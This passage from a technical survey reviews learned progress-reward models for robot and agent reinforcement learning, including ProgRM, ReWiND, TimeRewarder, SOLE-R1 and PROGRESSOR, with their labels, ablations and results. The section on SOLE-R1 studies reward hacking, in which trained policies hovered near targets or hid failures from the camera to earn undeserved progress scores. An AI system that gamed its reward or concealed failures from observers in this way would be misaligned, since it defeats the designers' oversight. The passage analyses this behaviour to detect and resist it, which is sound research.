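ProgRM's labels never fall, so if the agent leaves the article by mistake, the label stays at 0.75. The trained model can still be more accurate than its labels, because it receives the current screen as well as the list of past actions. In one example, the predicted progress fell when the agent went back after a search, then rose again when it recovered.

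The recipe can also give credit for wrong actions. For example, an agent might search correctly but then open the wrong article and bookmark it. If the bookmark button is the same on every page, the agent's last action matches the fourth position, and the rule as written labels this failure 1.00. The researchers found a related error in the trained model, which sometimes scored a run highly when the task asked for a thumbs-up and the agent gave a thumbs-down.

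### ProgRM against rewards for the outcome alone

ProgRM tests its reward model on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app. This benchmark already gives rewards at certain milestones, so the paper also trains a second version that takes its key steps from those milestones. The baseline is an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether a finished run succeeded. All three reinforcement-learning agents start from the same imitation policy.

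| Training | Tasks completed out of 150 |
|---|---|
| imitation only | 84 |
| outcome reward | 88 |
| ProgRM with recipes | 89 |
| ProgRM with the benchmark's milestones | 93 |

The version with recipes, the method's main appeal, completed one more task than the version with the outcome reward, and the version with milestones completed five more. Longer training raised the milestone version's total to 101 tasks, but the paper does not report equally long training with the outcome reward.

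Part of the gain may also come from recognising success more reliably. The outcome model wrongly marked 22% of its agent's runs as successful, compared with 7.3% and 1.3% for the two ProgRM models. An agent learns badly from a reward that counts so many failures as successes, even if it needs no help with intermediate steps. The intermediate rewards may have mattered too, since repeating useless actions became a less common cause of failure.

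### Learning the contributions from the outcome

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, do without progress labels. Their estimator gives each action a contribution c_t, and training adjusts the contributions so that they add up to the final reward R. The error for one run is

(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T − R)².

The agent then receives a weighted sum of c_t and a bonus for any command that the environment can execute.

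This avoids deciding in advance what each step is worth, but the total gives little information about how to divide it among the steps. In one run of the hot-potato task, the agent takes the potato, heats it and puts it on the table, for a reward of 1. In another, it takes and heats the potato but leaves it in a drawer, for a reward of 0. Both columns of contributions fit these two runs perfectly.

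| Action | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| takes the potato | 0 | 0.4 |
| heats it | 0 | 0.4 |
| puts it on the table | 1 | 0.2 |
| leaves it in the drawer | 0 | −0.8 |

The first solution is the same as the sparse reward. More runs narrow the choice, because useful actions occur more often in successful runs, but a low error doesn't guarantee the second solution. ProgRM instead assumes that every key step contributes equally.

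On AlfWorld tasks outside the training set, Wang, Leong and colleagues' agent succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the same learning algorithm with only the final reward. With the bonus for executable commands but without the learned contributions, the agent still succeeded 77.6% of the time, so the learned contributions raised the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* applies SARM's idea to text-based agents. It splits runs at milestones and uses time-based shaping between them. On long AlfWorld tasks, its agents succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, a common method that compares whole attempts at the same task. The paper's method also calculates advantages differently, so the shaping may account for only part of the gain.

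### Labels that fall during a mistake

In October 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released recordings in which people had marked the robot's mistakes, such as drops and empty grasps. Their labels rise linearly within each stage, as SARM's do, until a mistake begins. During a mistake of L frames, the label falls on every frame by

β = min(α, v/L),

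where α is the rate at which it was rising and v is its value when the mistake began. The v/L term keeps it from dropping below zero. Afterwards it climbs at a new rate,

α⁺ = (B − (v − βL)) / (frames left in the stage),

where B is the label at the end of the stage.

Suppose the progress label rises from 0.20 to 0.60 over a 100-frame stage, so α = 0.004 per frame. At frame 50, when the label is 0.40, the robot drops a bottle and takes 20 frames to get it back. During those frames the label falls by β, the smaller of 0.004 and 0.40/20 = 0.02, per frame. It therefore drops by 0.08 to 0.32. Over the remaining 30 frames, it rises by (0.60 − 0.32)/30, or about 0.0093, per frame. Plain interpolation would have put the label at 0.48 at frame 70, when the mistake ended.

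The label correctly falls during a mistake, but the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A bottle that drops in five frames lowers the label by 0.02, while a harmless fumble of 60 frames could lower it by 0.24. The recovery rate is also odd, because the label then rises at more than twice the normal rate in every later frame of the stage, including during movements that have nothing to do with the bottle. Anyone who used these gains to choose which actions to copy would favour the ends of stages in which something had gone wrong.

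Wang, Niu and colleagues trained both SARM and their own progress model, REMORA, on these labels. REMORA's average error was 1.1 percentage points on parcel handling and 3.3 on scanning medicine bottles, compared with 1.8 and 3.5 for SARM. On the bottles, SARM ranked the moments of a recording slightly better. Both models learned from the falling labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether such labels are better than rising ones, and no robot learned from either model.

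REMORA predicts a probability for each level of progress and reports the peak closest to its previous estimate. When scenes look alike, it therefore need not report a value between two plausible stages. Reporting the median instead of this peak raised the error on the bottles from 3.3 to 6.0 points.

### Event2Reward: marking the direction and not the amount

Event2Reward, a method by Nie and colleagues, keeps time labels for successful recordings without setbacks. For other recordings, annotators mark an event and a moment before it, and training penalises predictions that break the relation between the two. This way, nobody has to choose how far a label should fall.

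| Event | What the prediction during or after the event should be |
|---|---|
| stall | within 0.02 of the prediction before it |
| loss, then recovery | lower than the predictions before the loss and after the recovery, by a margin of up to 0.1 |
| no further progress | no higher than the prediction at the last advance |
| loss without recovery | at least 0.1 lower than the prediction before it |

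For a loss with recovery, the penalty is the square of

p_t − min(p_before, p_after) + m,

or zero if that number is negative, where m is the margin. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 while a robot holds a cup, 0.52 when the cup has fallen and 0.55 when the robot has picked it up again. With m = 0.1, the penalty is (0.52 − 0.50 + 0.10)² = 0.0144. It disappears once the prediction for the fallen cup is 0.40 or less. Nobody has to say how much progress the drop cost.

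Nie and colleagues tested the relations separately from the rest of their system. They continued training one reward model in several ways, then used each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. The figures are success rates averaged over policy training.

| Further training of the reward model | Average success |
|---|---|
| time labels | 19.6% |
| time labels and preferences for successful over failed recordings | 19.4% |
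| time labels and marked events | 36.7% |
| the same mixture of recordings, with the event penalty switched off | 19.1% |

The gain came from the marks showing where progress had stalled or gone backwards. Seeing more failures did not help, and neither did learning which recordings had failed. This is strong evidence that time labels leave out information an agent needs.

Time labels were still necessary. A model that continued training on events alone satisfied more of the marked relations, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within a recording, so it gave almost no reward. The combined model satisfied 54% of the relations in unseen recordings of unrecovered losses, compared with 42% for time labels alone. The policy therefore improved greatly without an especially accurate detector.

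The full system also beat other learned rewards. On the three real insertion tasks, Event2Reward reached 60.0%, while the best of the others, Robometer, reached 37.8%. Robometer combines time labels with preferences between recordings.

### Annotation, stage weights and the demonstrated order

Marking stages and marking events both take human time, but the amounts differ greatly. SARM used 700 marked recordings for T-shirts alone. Nie and colleagues had people inspect about 100,000 recordings and annotate the more than 72,000 they kept, but adapting the model to a new real task then took only about one minute of marking on five flawed attempts. Mistakes can also be scarce, as in the parcel recordings of Wang, Niu and colleagues, which contain 18 marked mistakes in 1,953 demonstrations. ProgRM needs no marking, but it needs successful runs to compare, and it used a handwritten run for any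 task the agents had never completed.

Stage weights have to be chosen, because marking the stages in a demonstration doesn't determine how much progress each one is worth. If Chen, Yu and colleagues had given each of the five T-shirt stages 20%, an average second of taking the shirt from the pile would have counted for 11 times as much progress as an average second of folding. Weighting stages by their usual duration removes that imbalance but brings back the assumption that time measures progress. A brief, difficult action gets a small share, and beginners who flatten shirts slowly would make flattening worth more. These choices matter most when progress gains determine which actions a robot copies, because the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply there.

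Stages and recipes also favour the order in which people or agents happened to do the task. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded every recording that was missing a stage, so they would have discarded a demonstration that began with the shirt already flat. Wang, Niu and colleagues handle this better by giving credit at the start for stages that are already complete, such as when a parcel's label already faces up.

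ProgRM's recipes can discourage an agent from taking an equally good route. Suppose an agent finds the bread article by opening a menu and choosing a category, then opens the article and bookmarks it. If every successful run had used the search box, the first two actions earn nothing, opening the article earns 0.75 and the bookmark earns 0.25. Both routes take four actions and earn 1.00 in total, but the search route earns some of its reward earlier. With ProgRM's discount factor of 0.9, the search route is worth 0.86 at the start and the menu route 0.79, so the agent has a reason to search only because earlier successful agents did.

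## Reversed demonstration videos: ReWiND and TimeRewarder

Good demonstrations contain few setbacks, and marking them by hand takes time. Playing a successful recording backwards is an easier way to get examples of lost progress. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the cup going back down to the table, so its progress labels can decrease. Two methods from 2025, ReWiND (May) and TimeRewarder (September), use reversed demonstrations this way.

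Without such examples, a reward model may never predict a decrease in progress. Every frame of a time-labelled demonstration has a higher label than the frame before it, so a model that receives the video so far can fit this data perfectly by raising its prediction at every frame, whatever the frame shows. Averaging corrected the label of the dropped mug in the mug game, but it doesn't help here because a model that receives the earlier frames can tell a dropped mug from an untouched one. If the training data includes a dropped mug, the label rises there too, so the model doesn't learn to lower its prediction when an agent drops one.

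### Cutting and rewinding a video

*ReWiND* cuts a demonstration at a random frame i and then adds the k frames before the cut in reverse order. The forward part keeps its labels, t/T, and the jth reversed frame gets

(i − j)/T.

The rewound video omits the frames after the cut, but T is still the length of the original recording. Here is a ten-frame video cut at frame 7 and rewound by three frames.

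| Position in the new clip | Original frame | Label | Prediction from counting frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the gripper closes on a cup at frame 7, the last three frames look as if the robot has let go of it. A model that only counts frames predicts progress perfectly on the original recording, but its predictions for these three frames are wrong by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

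During training, *ReWiND* rewinds each video with 80% probability. In a tenth of those cases, it rewinds only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed. It also pairs some videos with the wrong instruction and labels them 0, which keeps the model from rewarding competent movement towards the wrong goal.

ReWiND's network is a transformer, which needs some information about frame order to tell a push from a pull. Transformers usually get this from a position marker on every frame, but the model could then read progress directly from the markers. As a further precaution, ReWiND marks only the first frame. This makes counting frames harder but still possible. If the network averages over the t frames so far, the first frame's marker has a weight of 1/t, which reveals t.

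### How much rewinding helped

The researchers tested the reward model on 17 simulated tasks that it had not trained on. For each task, they collected two failures, two near-successes and two successes from agents at various points in their training. They used rank correlation to measure whether the average predicted reward put the three groups in the right order, with 1 being a perfect score. The gap in the table is the average difference in reward between neighbouring groups.

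| Reward model | Rank correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| without rewinding | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| without reworded instructions | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| with a position marker on every frame | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| LIV-FT, the best rival | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| VLC | −0.18 | −0.15 |

VLC learns to score later frames of a demonstration above earlier ones, and it tended to rank failures above successes. ReWiND did much worse without rewinding, but it also did much worse without training on several wordings of each instruction, which has no obvious connection to recognising failure. With two videos of each kind per task, some of either drop could be noise.

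Adding position markers to every frame raised the correlation between predicted progress and time from 0.79 to 0.85 on successful videos of new tasks, but worsened the ranking of failures and successes. The visible turn counter in NetHack had the same effect.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for rewinding, from a much larger model. The team trained a vision-language model on more than a million recordings, including many real failures, then removed one part of the training at a time and measured how well the model ranked attempts by unfamiliar robots. Without rewinding, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the gap in final reward between successes and failures fell from 0.32 to 0.15. Removing the comparisons with real failed or flawed attempts lowered the two figures less, to 0.59 and 0.24. This is probably because most of the real failures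 were labelled only by which of two attempts was better, whereas the rewound clips had a falling label on every reversed frame.

However, training on rewound videos does not make a small model generalize. When Liang and colleagues retrained ReWiND's own network on their million recordings, it scored 0.01 on the same ranking test, no better than chance. This test was harder than ReWiND's intended setting, which includes a few demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. Without those demonstrations, its rank correlation in the original experiments dropped from 0.82 to 0.18.

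### Learning new tasks with ReWiND

*ReWiND* aims to teach a robot a task from a written instruction, with no demonstrations of that task. The simulated experiments used Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The researchers trained the reward model and an initial policy on 20 tasks with five scripted demonstrations each, and also trained the reward model on about 356,000 recordings from a public robot dataset. The policy then practised eight new tasks for 100,000 steps each.

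The agent received the predicted progress at every step, which is a level reward, and a bonus of 200 on success. This bonus is large enough to make finishing worth more than waiting near the goal.

After practice, the success rate with ReWiND was 79%, compared with about 40% for VLC. These figures average only the middle half of the runs. An agent that received only the success bonus stayed near zero and ended up slightly worse than before it practised. Every agent received the same bonus, so the improvement came from the progress predictions.

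The real-robot test used a pair of cheap arms with noisy controls. Two of the five tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, were similar to the training data. The other three added clutter, a new arrangement of objects or an unfamiliar instruction ("fruit-colored object"). An hour of practice, or about 200 attempts per task, raised average success from 12% to 68% with ReWiND and from 8% to 10% with VLC. After each attempt, a person judged whether it had succeeded and reset the scene.

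*ReWiND* reports that training with its reward did not improve a policy that confidently performed the wrong task, partly because the training method penalised large departures from the initial policy. The reward model also scored a successful plate-scrubbing demonstration badly, probably because the sponge was often not visible to the camera and the public dataset had no two-armed robots.

### TimeRewarder: the signed time between two frames

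Liu and colleagues obtain negative examples without constructing any failed clips. Their model, TimeRewarder, receives two frames from the same demonstration, at positions u and v, and learns to predict

d = (v − u)/(T − 1).

In a ten-frame video, the distance from frame 4 to frame 7 is 3/9, or 0.33, and the distance from frame 7 to frame 4 is −0.33. Moving one frame forward gives a distance of 0.11, and moving one frame back gives −0.11. The model receives a pair of still images, so it has no motion that could look unnatural in reverse and no sequence of frames to count.

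An agent needs accurate predictions for neighbouring frames, so training samples short gaps more often, choosing a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a ten-frame video, about 35% of the sampled pairs would be neighbours and 4% would span the whole video.

During practice, the reward for moving from frame o_t to frame o_{t+1} is

r_t = F(o_t, o_{t+1}) + α × success,

where F is the predicted distance, used as a difference reward, and success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues set α to ten times the largest progress reward in roughly the first 100 attempts, though other values worked about as well.

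Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer, pulling a lever and pushing a kettle with a stick. For each task, the reward model learned from 100 videos of a scripted expert, and the agent then had 200,000 interactions with the simulator. The agent succeeded nearly every time on nine of the ten tasks. TimeRewarder also led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than other learned rewards on nine tasks, and it beat Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward on nine. They suggest that the hand-designed reward gives too little guidance before the robot touches the object.

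Without the reversed pairs, success fell sharply at pushing the kettle and putting a basketball in a basket, because the model scored failed grasps as partial progress. Comparing pairs of frames also worked better than predicting each frame's position in the video, the ordinary time label, and rewarding the change in that prediction.

On three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined one Meta-World video with 20 recordings of a person doing the task by hand. Agents trained on the combination did much better than agents trained on either source alone.

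However, when Liu and colleagues removed the success signal, no agent completed a task within 200,000 interactions, although some learned to do part of one.

### Why these tasks suited time labels

ReWiND and TimeRewarder are the strongest evidence that rewards learned from elapsed time can train useful policies. In both, agents practised with the reward and reached high success rates. In the PRIME experiments, by contrast, using time labels to choose which recorded actions to imitate made policies worse.

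Meta-World's tasks helped because their scripted experts don't hesitate or fumble, so equal amounts of time correspond fairly well to equal amounts of progress. Liu and colleagues justify their labels by assuming an optimal expert, and scripted demonstrations come much closer to that than beginners' demonstrations of folding shirts. ReWiND's real-robot results, which used demonstrations recorded by people, show that scripts aren't necessary.

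The tasks were also short, with a limit of 128 steps in ReWiND's simulations, and most scenes appeared at only one stage of the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TimeRewarder performs poorly on tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion.

Many of the tasks are also reversible. An agent that pushes a drawer shut when it should open it produces almost the same images as a drawer-opening video played backwards. Two of the eight new tasks in the ReWiND simulations, closing a window and locking a door, are the reverse of training tasks. The reward model had already seen similar motions in the rewound clips, but they were labeled as lost progress on the opposite instruction.

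### When a failure does not look like a reversed success

How well a reversed video can stand in for a failure depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | What the reversed success shows | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| the gripper misses the cup and comes away empty | the gripper backs away from the cup | close |
| the cup slips from a raised gripper | the gripper lowers the cup to the table | similar ending, different motion |
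| nuts land beside the plate | nuts rise from the plate into the cup | none |
| a part snaps during assembly | the robot removes an intact part | none |
| the robot picks up the wrong object | the robot puts down the right one | none |

*ReWiND* acknowledges that some rewound clips are physically impossible, but argues that this does no harm because the model will never see such clips in use. This is reasonable, but the greater danger is a failure that does occur in use and that no rewound clip resembles. For example, no frame of a successful pour shows nuts on the table, whether the video runs forwards or backwards. TimeRewarder's frame pairs don't include such failures either. After a spill, the tilted, empty cup looks like the end of a successful pour, so the predicted distance may well be positive.

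Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, observed this problem in practice. They trained ReWiND on a large public collection of demonstrations and gave it a video in which a robot pours nuts from a cup and some miss the plate. The predicted reward kept rising during the spill. In another video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three reward models they tested gave the video high rewards.

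Tian and colleagues also compared the models with people's scores for real robot attempts. On picking up and placing objects, the three models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, agreement was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models because it sums the predicted rewards over each attempt, which can favour a long failure over a quick success.

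One objection is that cameras miss much of what matters, such as the force of a grip. Liang and colleagues list this as a limitation of Robometer, which may not recognise a failure until it becomes visible. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge the attempts accurately without feeling the forces. A spill is visible, so in that case the problem is what the model has learned.

Robometer's predictions show a similar contrast between drops and spills. In one example from Liang and colleagues, its estimate fell sharply when a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder. But *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) shows a failed pour in which the estimate climbed to 0.77, apparently because the cup moved as it would in a success. A person had scored that attempt 0.4. Robometer did fairly well at detecting failures when robots poured pebbles. Its training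 data included real failures, so rewinding alone can't explain its behaviour in either example.

### Real and simulated failures

Simulation can produce failures that reversing a video cannot. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) caused collisions by switching off a simulated robot's obstacle avoidance, missed grasps by shifting the target, and drops by twisting the gripper while it carried an object. Its labels rise until the failure and then decay, or climb again if the robot recovers.

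On Fang and colleagues' test recordings, the resulting model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best alternative. On real-robot recordings, its error rose to 0.259, compared with 0.480. The test labels came from the same scheme that the model had learned, which favours it over models trained on other labels. The alternatives also differed from it in much more than their failure data, so the results don't establish that simulated failures work better than rewound videos.

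Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested whether more realistic failures lead to better policies. They started with Robometer, which had already been trained on rewound videos, and adapted it with five or ten recordings per task, most of them failures. The failures came from four sources: a person guiding the robot's arm, the robot's own attempts, a person doing the task by hand, and simulation. A robot then practised three tasks with each version of the reward.

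Average success after practice was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Even videos of human hands helped. When the task was stacking cups, the original model predicted progress of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, and practising with that reward lowered success from 45% to 5%.

Failures may not account for the whole gain, because the adapted models had also learned from successful demonstrations of the same tasks. In a separate test on recorded attempts, adapting the model on ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved its rankings, but using twenty made them worse than they were without adaptation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or the longer training that came with it caused the decline.

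## Policies that exploit a progress reward: SOLE-R1 and PROGRESSOR

Training with a flawed progress reward can make a robot perform worse than before, as happened in the cup-stacking test. During training, the agent reaches many states that appear in no demonstration, and the reward model overrates some of them. The agent then learns to favour actions that lead to those states, so the model's largest errors matter more than its average error.

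Suppose an agent visits states whose true progress is 0.2, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.58 among 100 such states and about 0.78 among 10,000, even though every state's true progress is 0.2. An agent that settles on one of these overrated states is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Underrated states cause a less obvious problem, because the agent has no reason to return to them even when the next useful action starts there.

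*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often policies exploit a model's progress estimates when those estimates are the only reward. It also trained a model to resist this exploitation.

### How SOLE-R1 learns to report progress

SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. It receives an instruction, the first frame of a video, the most recent frames and its own previous progress estimate. For each new frame, it writes a short explanation of what has changed, then a progress score between −100 and 100. During training, the researchers withheld the previous estimate 30% of the time so that the model would not rely on it too much.

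The training data include failures made in a kitchen simulator. A program picks a moment in an expert demonstration and runs several random actions from there. The recording then either ends or shows the robot recovering by moving in a straight line to a later state of the demonstration. The random actions can start anywhere in the demonstration, such as just after the robot grasps a cup, whereas in RewardPrediction they occurred only at the ends. The researchers also balanced the failures by stage. Picking up and placing an object has seven levels, from never approaching the object to placing it, and each level makes up about 14% of the recordings.

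Random steps in the middle of a task need labels that can fall, and the simulator makes this possible because it knows where everything is. The researchers compute

y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to goal),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that they tune for each task. The label is then

v = (y_max − y) / (y_max − y_min).

Here is an invented example with β = 0.5 and distances in centimetres.

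| Moment | Gripper to object | Object to goal | y | Label | Time label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20 | 40 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| grasps the cup | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| carries it halfway | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| drops it during random actions | 10 | 26 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| grasps it again | 0 | 26 | 13 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| puts it in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the cup drops, the distance label falls but the time label keeps rising. The distance label can also be wrong, since a cup held against the outside of a closed cabinet is very close to a goal inside it.

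The printed formula can also mislabel failures, because it takes the largest and smallest y from the same recording. If a recording stopped just after the first grasp, y would fall from 30 to 20, and the grasp would get a label of 1. The researchers presumably take the range from the complete demonstration, but they don't say so.

Nobody can rerun the robot or look up object positions for real videos, so Schroeder and colleagues play parts of the video backwards, much as *ReWiND* does, sometimes with one reversal inside another. Frame t gets the time label (t − 1)/(T − 1), and a reversed frame keeps its original label. By the paper's counts, about 18% of the 1.2 million progress examples come from real videos and the rest from simulation. SOLE-R1's results are therefore evidence mostly about distance labels rather than time labels.

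The model first learns to imitate explanations and scores together. The explanations for simulated videos start from templates, which might say that the gripper has moved closer while the object has stayed put. Other language models then vary the wording. Because the score makes up only a few words of each answer, a second stage of training focuses on the score. The model writes eight answers for each example, and each answer gets a reward that shrinks exponentially as the error in its score grows. Robots succeeded more often with the final model than with the version from the first stage.

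### Forty tasks with no other reward

The researchers tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks, six of them on a real robot arm and the rest in four simulators. Each robot started from a random policy and received no demonstrations or success signal. On the real arm, training lasted two hours, or roughly 150 attempts of 20 steps each.

The robot received a level reward, which can discourage finishing the task, but only if success ends the episode. Evaluation episodes run for a fixed number of steps. If training episodes do too, the robot gets the most reward by finishing early and keeping the task complete. The researchers also tried potential-based shaping and found the plain level reward sufficient.

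Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward model, on seven with GPT-5, and on five with Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 and the Gemini models were the leading general models when the work began, but newer ones have since replaced them. Among models built specifically to score robot videos, Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% success on four tasks, all in Meta-World. Elsewhere, success with such models was close to zero.

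ReWiND did much better in its own experiments, but there the robot started with a trained policy and received a large bonus for success. Schroeder and colleagues note that ReWiND had trained on Meta-World demonstrations, which explains its better scores in Meta-World.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini was not entirely even. SOLE-R1 used a wrist camera and an external camera, while the general models used only the external one, which had worked best for them in a trial on ten simple tasks. The general models were also so slow that the researchers had them score only half of the frames on the real robot. Each real-robot task had a single training run, and a test attempt counted as successful if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it then dropped the object.

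### High scores without success

To find out why robots failed, the researchers compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the model predicted in an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest real reward in an attempt, averaged the same way. If a task has high perceived success and low true success, the policy is exploiting the model. If both are low, the model correctly predicted little progress, but its predictions did not guide the robot well enough for it to improve.

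Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were exploits. These models could count an object as lifted when the gripper hid it from the camera, or as grasped when the gripper was merely close to it. Policies learned to produce such views, and Schroeder and colleagues give the example of picking up a cube. Most of SOLE-R1's failures had low scores on both measures.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand, across all methods, and sorted the failures by their main cause.

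| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

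The samples are small, but the difference in false successes is large. SOLE-R1 scores conservatively, so it misses some progress. A button press may fall between two of the frames it scores, and it tends to give a low score when the frames don't show whether the gripper is holding anything. A robot trained with this reward may hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly, because none of the actions it tries changes the score much.

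Perceived success can overstate exploitation because it uses the highest score in an attempt, and one mistaken frame can make the attempt look like a hack. A robot with a level reward gains little from one such frame and much more from a state in which the mistake persists. The average score over an attempt would have shown more directly how much undeserved reward the policy collected.

### What random deviations add to reversed videos

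Schroeder and colleagues retrained the model without the failures produced by random actions but kept the reversed videos. Robots then exploited the reward much more often. They hovered near the target, lined up objects without finishing the task, or hid the failure from the camera.

Training data that contains only successes and reversals has no example of a gripper that closes beside the cup and rises without it. Random actions near the cup can produce such an example.

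Two other versions help narrow down the cause. Without the written explanations, the model's scores became flatter and noisier, and robots mostly failed for lack of guidance. Without the general training on spatial relations and changes between images, exploitation increased even though the data still included failures. A model needs both examples of failure and the ability to perceive differences such as that between touching a cup and holding it. The researchers plot these results without giving the number of exploits for each version, so it is hard to compare the sizes of the effects.

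### PROGRESSOR lowers its estimates during practice

SOLE-R1 does not change while a robot practises, so its training data have to cover in advance the mistakes the robot might make. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2024 and published at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025) instead updates its model on the agent's own attempts.

PROGRESSOR looks at three images, one from the start, one from the present and one of the goal. If they are frames i, j and g of a demonstration, the label is

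|j − i| / |g − i|,

which is linear interpolation between the two outer frames. The model predicts a normal distribution over progress, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward is μ minus 0.4 times the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread.

PROGRESSOR uses a method called *push-back* while the agent practises. For images from the agent's own attempts, the training target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate of progress. Images from demonstrations keep their usual labels.

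Suppose the model estimates progress at 0.80 for a gripper hovering beside a drawer handle, a state that appears in no demonstration. Each update sets the target to 0.9 times the current estimate, giving 0.72, then 0.65, then 0.58. If the model fits each target exactly, the estimate after ten updates is 0.80 × 0.9^10, or about 0.28, so the agent's incentive to hover there gradually weakens.

If experts also visit a state, their labels hold the estimate up. Let y be the expert's label and q the share of the training images of that state that come from the agent. The estimate f settles where

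f = (1 − q)y + q × 0.9f,

which gives

f = (1 − q)y / (1 − 0.9q).

Goal-proximity imitation labels the agent's states 0, so its estimate settles at (1 − q)y. The table compares the two for an expert label of 0.80.

| Share of images from the agent | Estimate with zero labels | Estimate with push-back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.00 | falls towards 0 |

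Push-back therefore lowers progress estimates much less for states that the agent shares with experts. The last row shows its main risk. If every expert pulled the handle but the agent opens the drawer by hooking its top edge, no demonstration includes the states along the new route. The estimates for those states fall by a tenth at each update, as they would for useless hovering. The open drawer still looks like the end of a demonstration, so the agent keeps some reward for finishing, but it loses guidance along the way.

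The entropy term can also work against push-back, which trains the model towards a lower mean but also towards a narrow distribution. Halving σ adds about 0.28 to the reward, the same as raising estimated progress from 0.40 to 0.68. In the drawer example, the first update lowers the mean by 0.08, but the total reward for hovering still rises if σ shrinks by more than about 18% at the same time.

### Did push-back help?

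Ayalew and colleagues trained agents on six Meta-World tasks without reward from the simulator, using 100 scripted demonstrations per task and averaging over five training runs. PROGRESSOR beat five other methods on most tasks. For opening a drawer and using a hammer, it needed only a tenth of the training budget to get more reward than the others. Removing push-back hurt performance most on the hammer and door-opening tasks.

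PROGRESSOR concludes that training on the agent's attempts is crucial, citing the failure of TCN, a method without such updates, on every task. An ablation in the paper weakens this argument. PROGRESSOR without push-back also had no such updates, yet it still beat all five rivals at opening a drawer and at reaching for a target, so TCN must have failed partly for other reasons.

The reaching task also gives some evidence that push-back can penalise good behaviour. The agent reached a high success rate within the first tenth of training, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model kept lowering its estimates for behaviour that had come to nearly match the expert's. They propose varying the factor of 0.9 during training.

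### Learning from demonstrations that include failures

The real-robot experiments test PROGRESSOR's estimates without push-back. The researchers trained the model on about 1.3 million frames of people working in kitchens and then kept it fixed. For each of four tasks, they recorded 20 successful demonstrations and 20 failures. In the failures, the robot missed a drawer or cup by a few centimetres, or stopped pushing a block halfway to its target.

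A policy then learned to imitate all 40 recordings, with each action weighted by e^(0.1r), where r is the model's reward for that moment. PROGRESSOR had the highest average success of the methods tested and did especially well at pushing the block and opening the drawer. Ma and colleagues' method, which scores shuffled frames with Gemini, did about as well on the other two tasks. In the block recordings, PROGRESSOR's estimates clearly separated successes from failures once the robot had stopped short of the target.

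However, the weights vary surprisingly little. If r lies between 0 and 1, the most advanced moment counts only about 1.1 times as much as the least advanced. Such a small adjustment probably would not remove the influence of 20 failures, and each policy had only 20 test attempts. The separation between good and bad recordings is better evidence for the model than the policy results.

PROGRESSOR also has trouble with repeated scenes. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes progress rises steadily, which may not be true of every task. A walking robot, for example, returns to the same posture on every stride, so one posture can match several levels of progress, but the model predicts a distribution with only one peak. The researchers suggest predicting several peaks or modelling cycles explicitly.

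### ProgAgent and other ways of handling unfamiliar states

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a similar three-image model for an agent that learns tasks one after another and must not forget the earlier ones. Its adjustment, also called push-back, is harsher because it pulls every estimate for the agent's attempts towards a distribution with a mean of zero and a large spread. The large spread marks the estimate as uncertain, whereas PROGRESSOR's target makes the lower estimate look certain.

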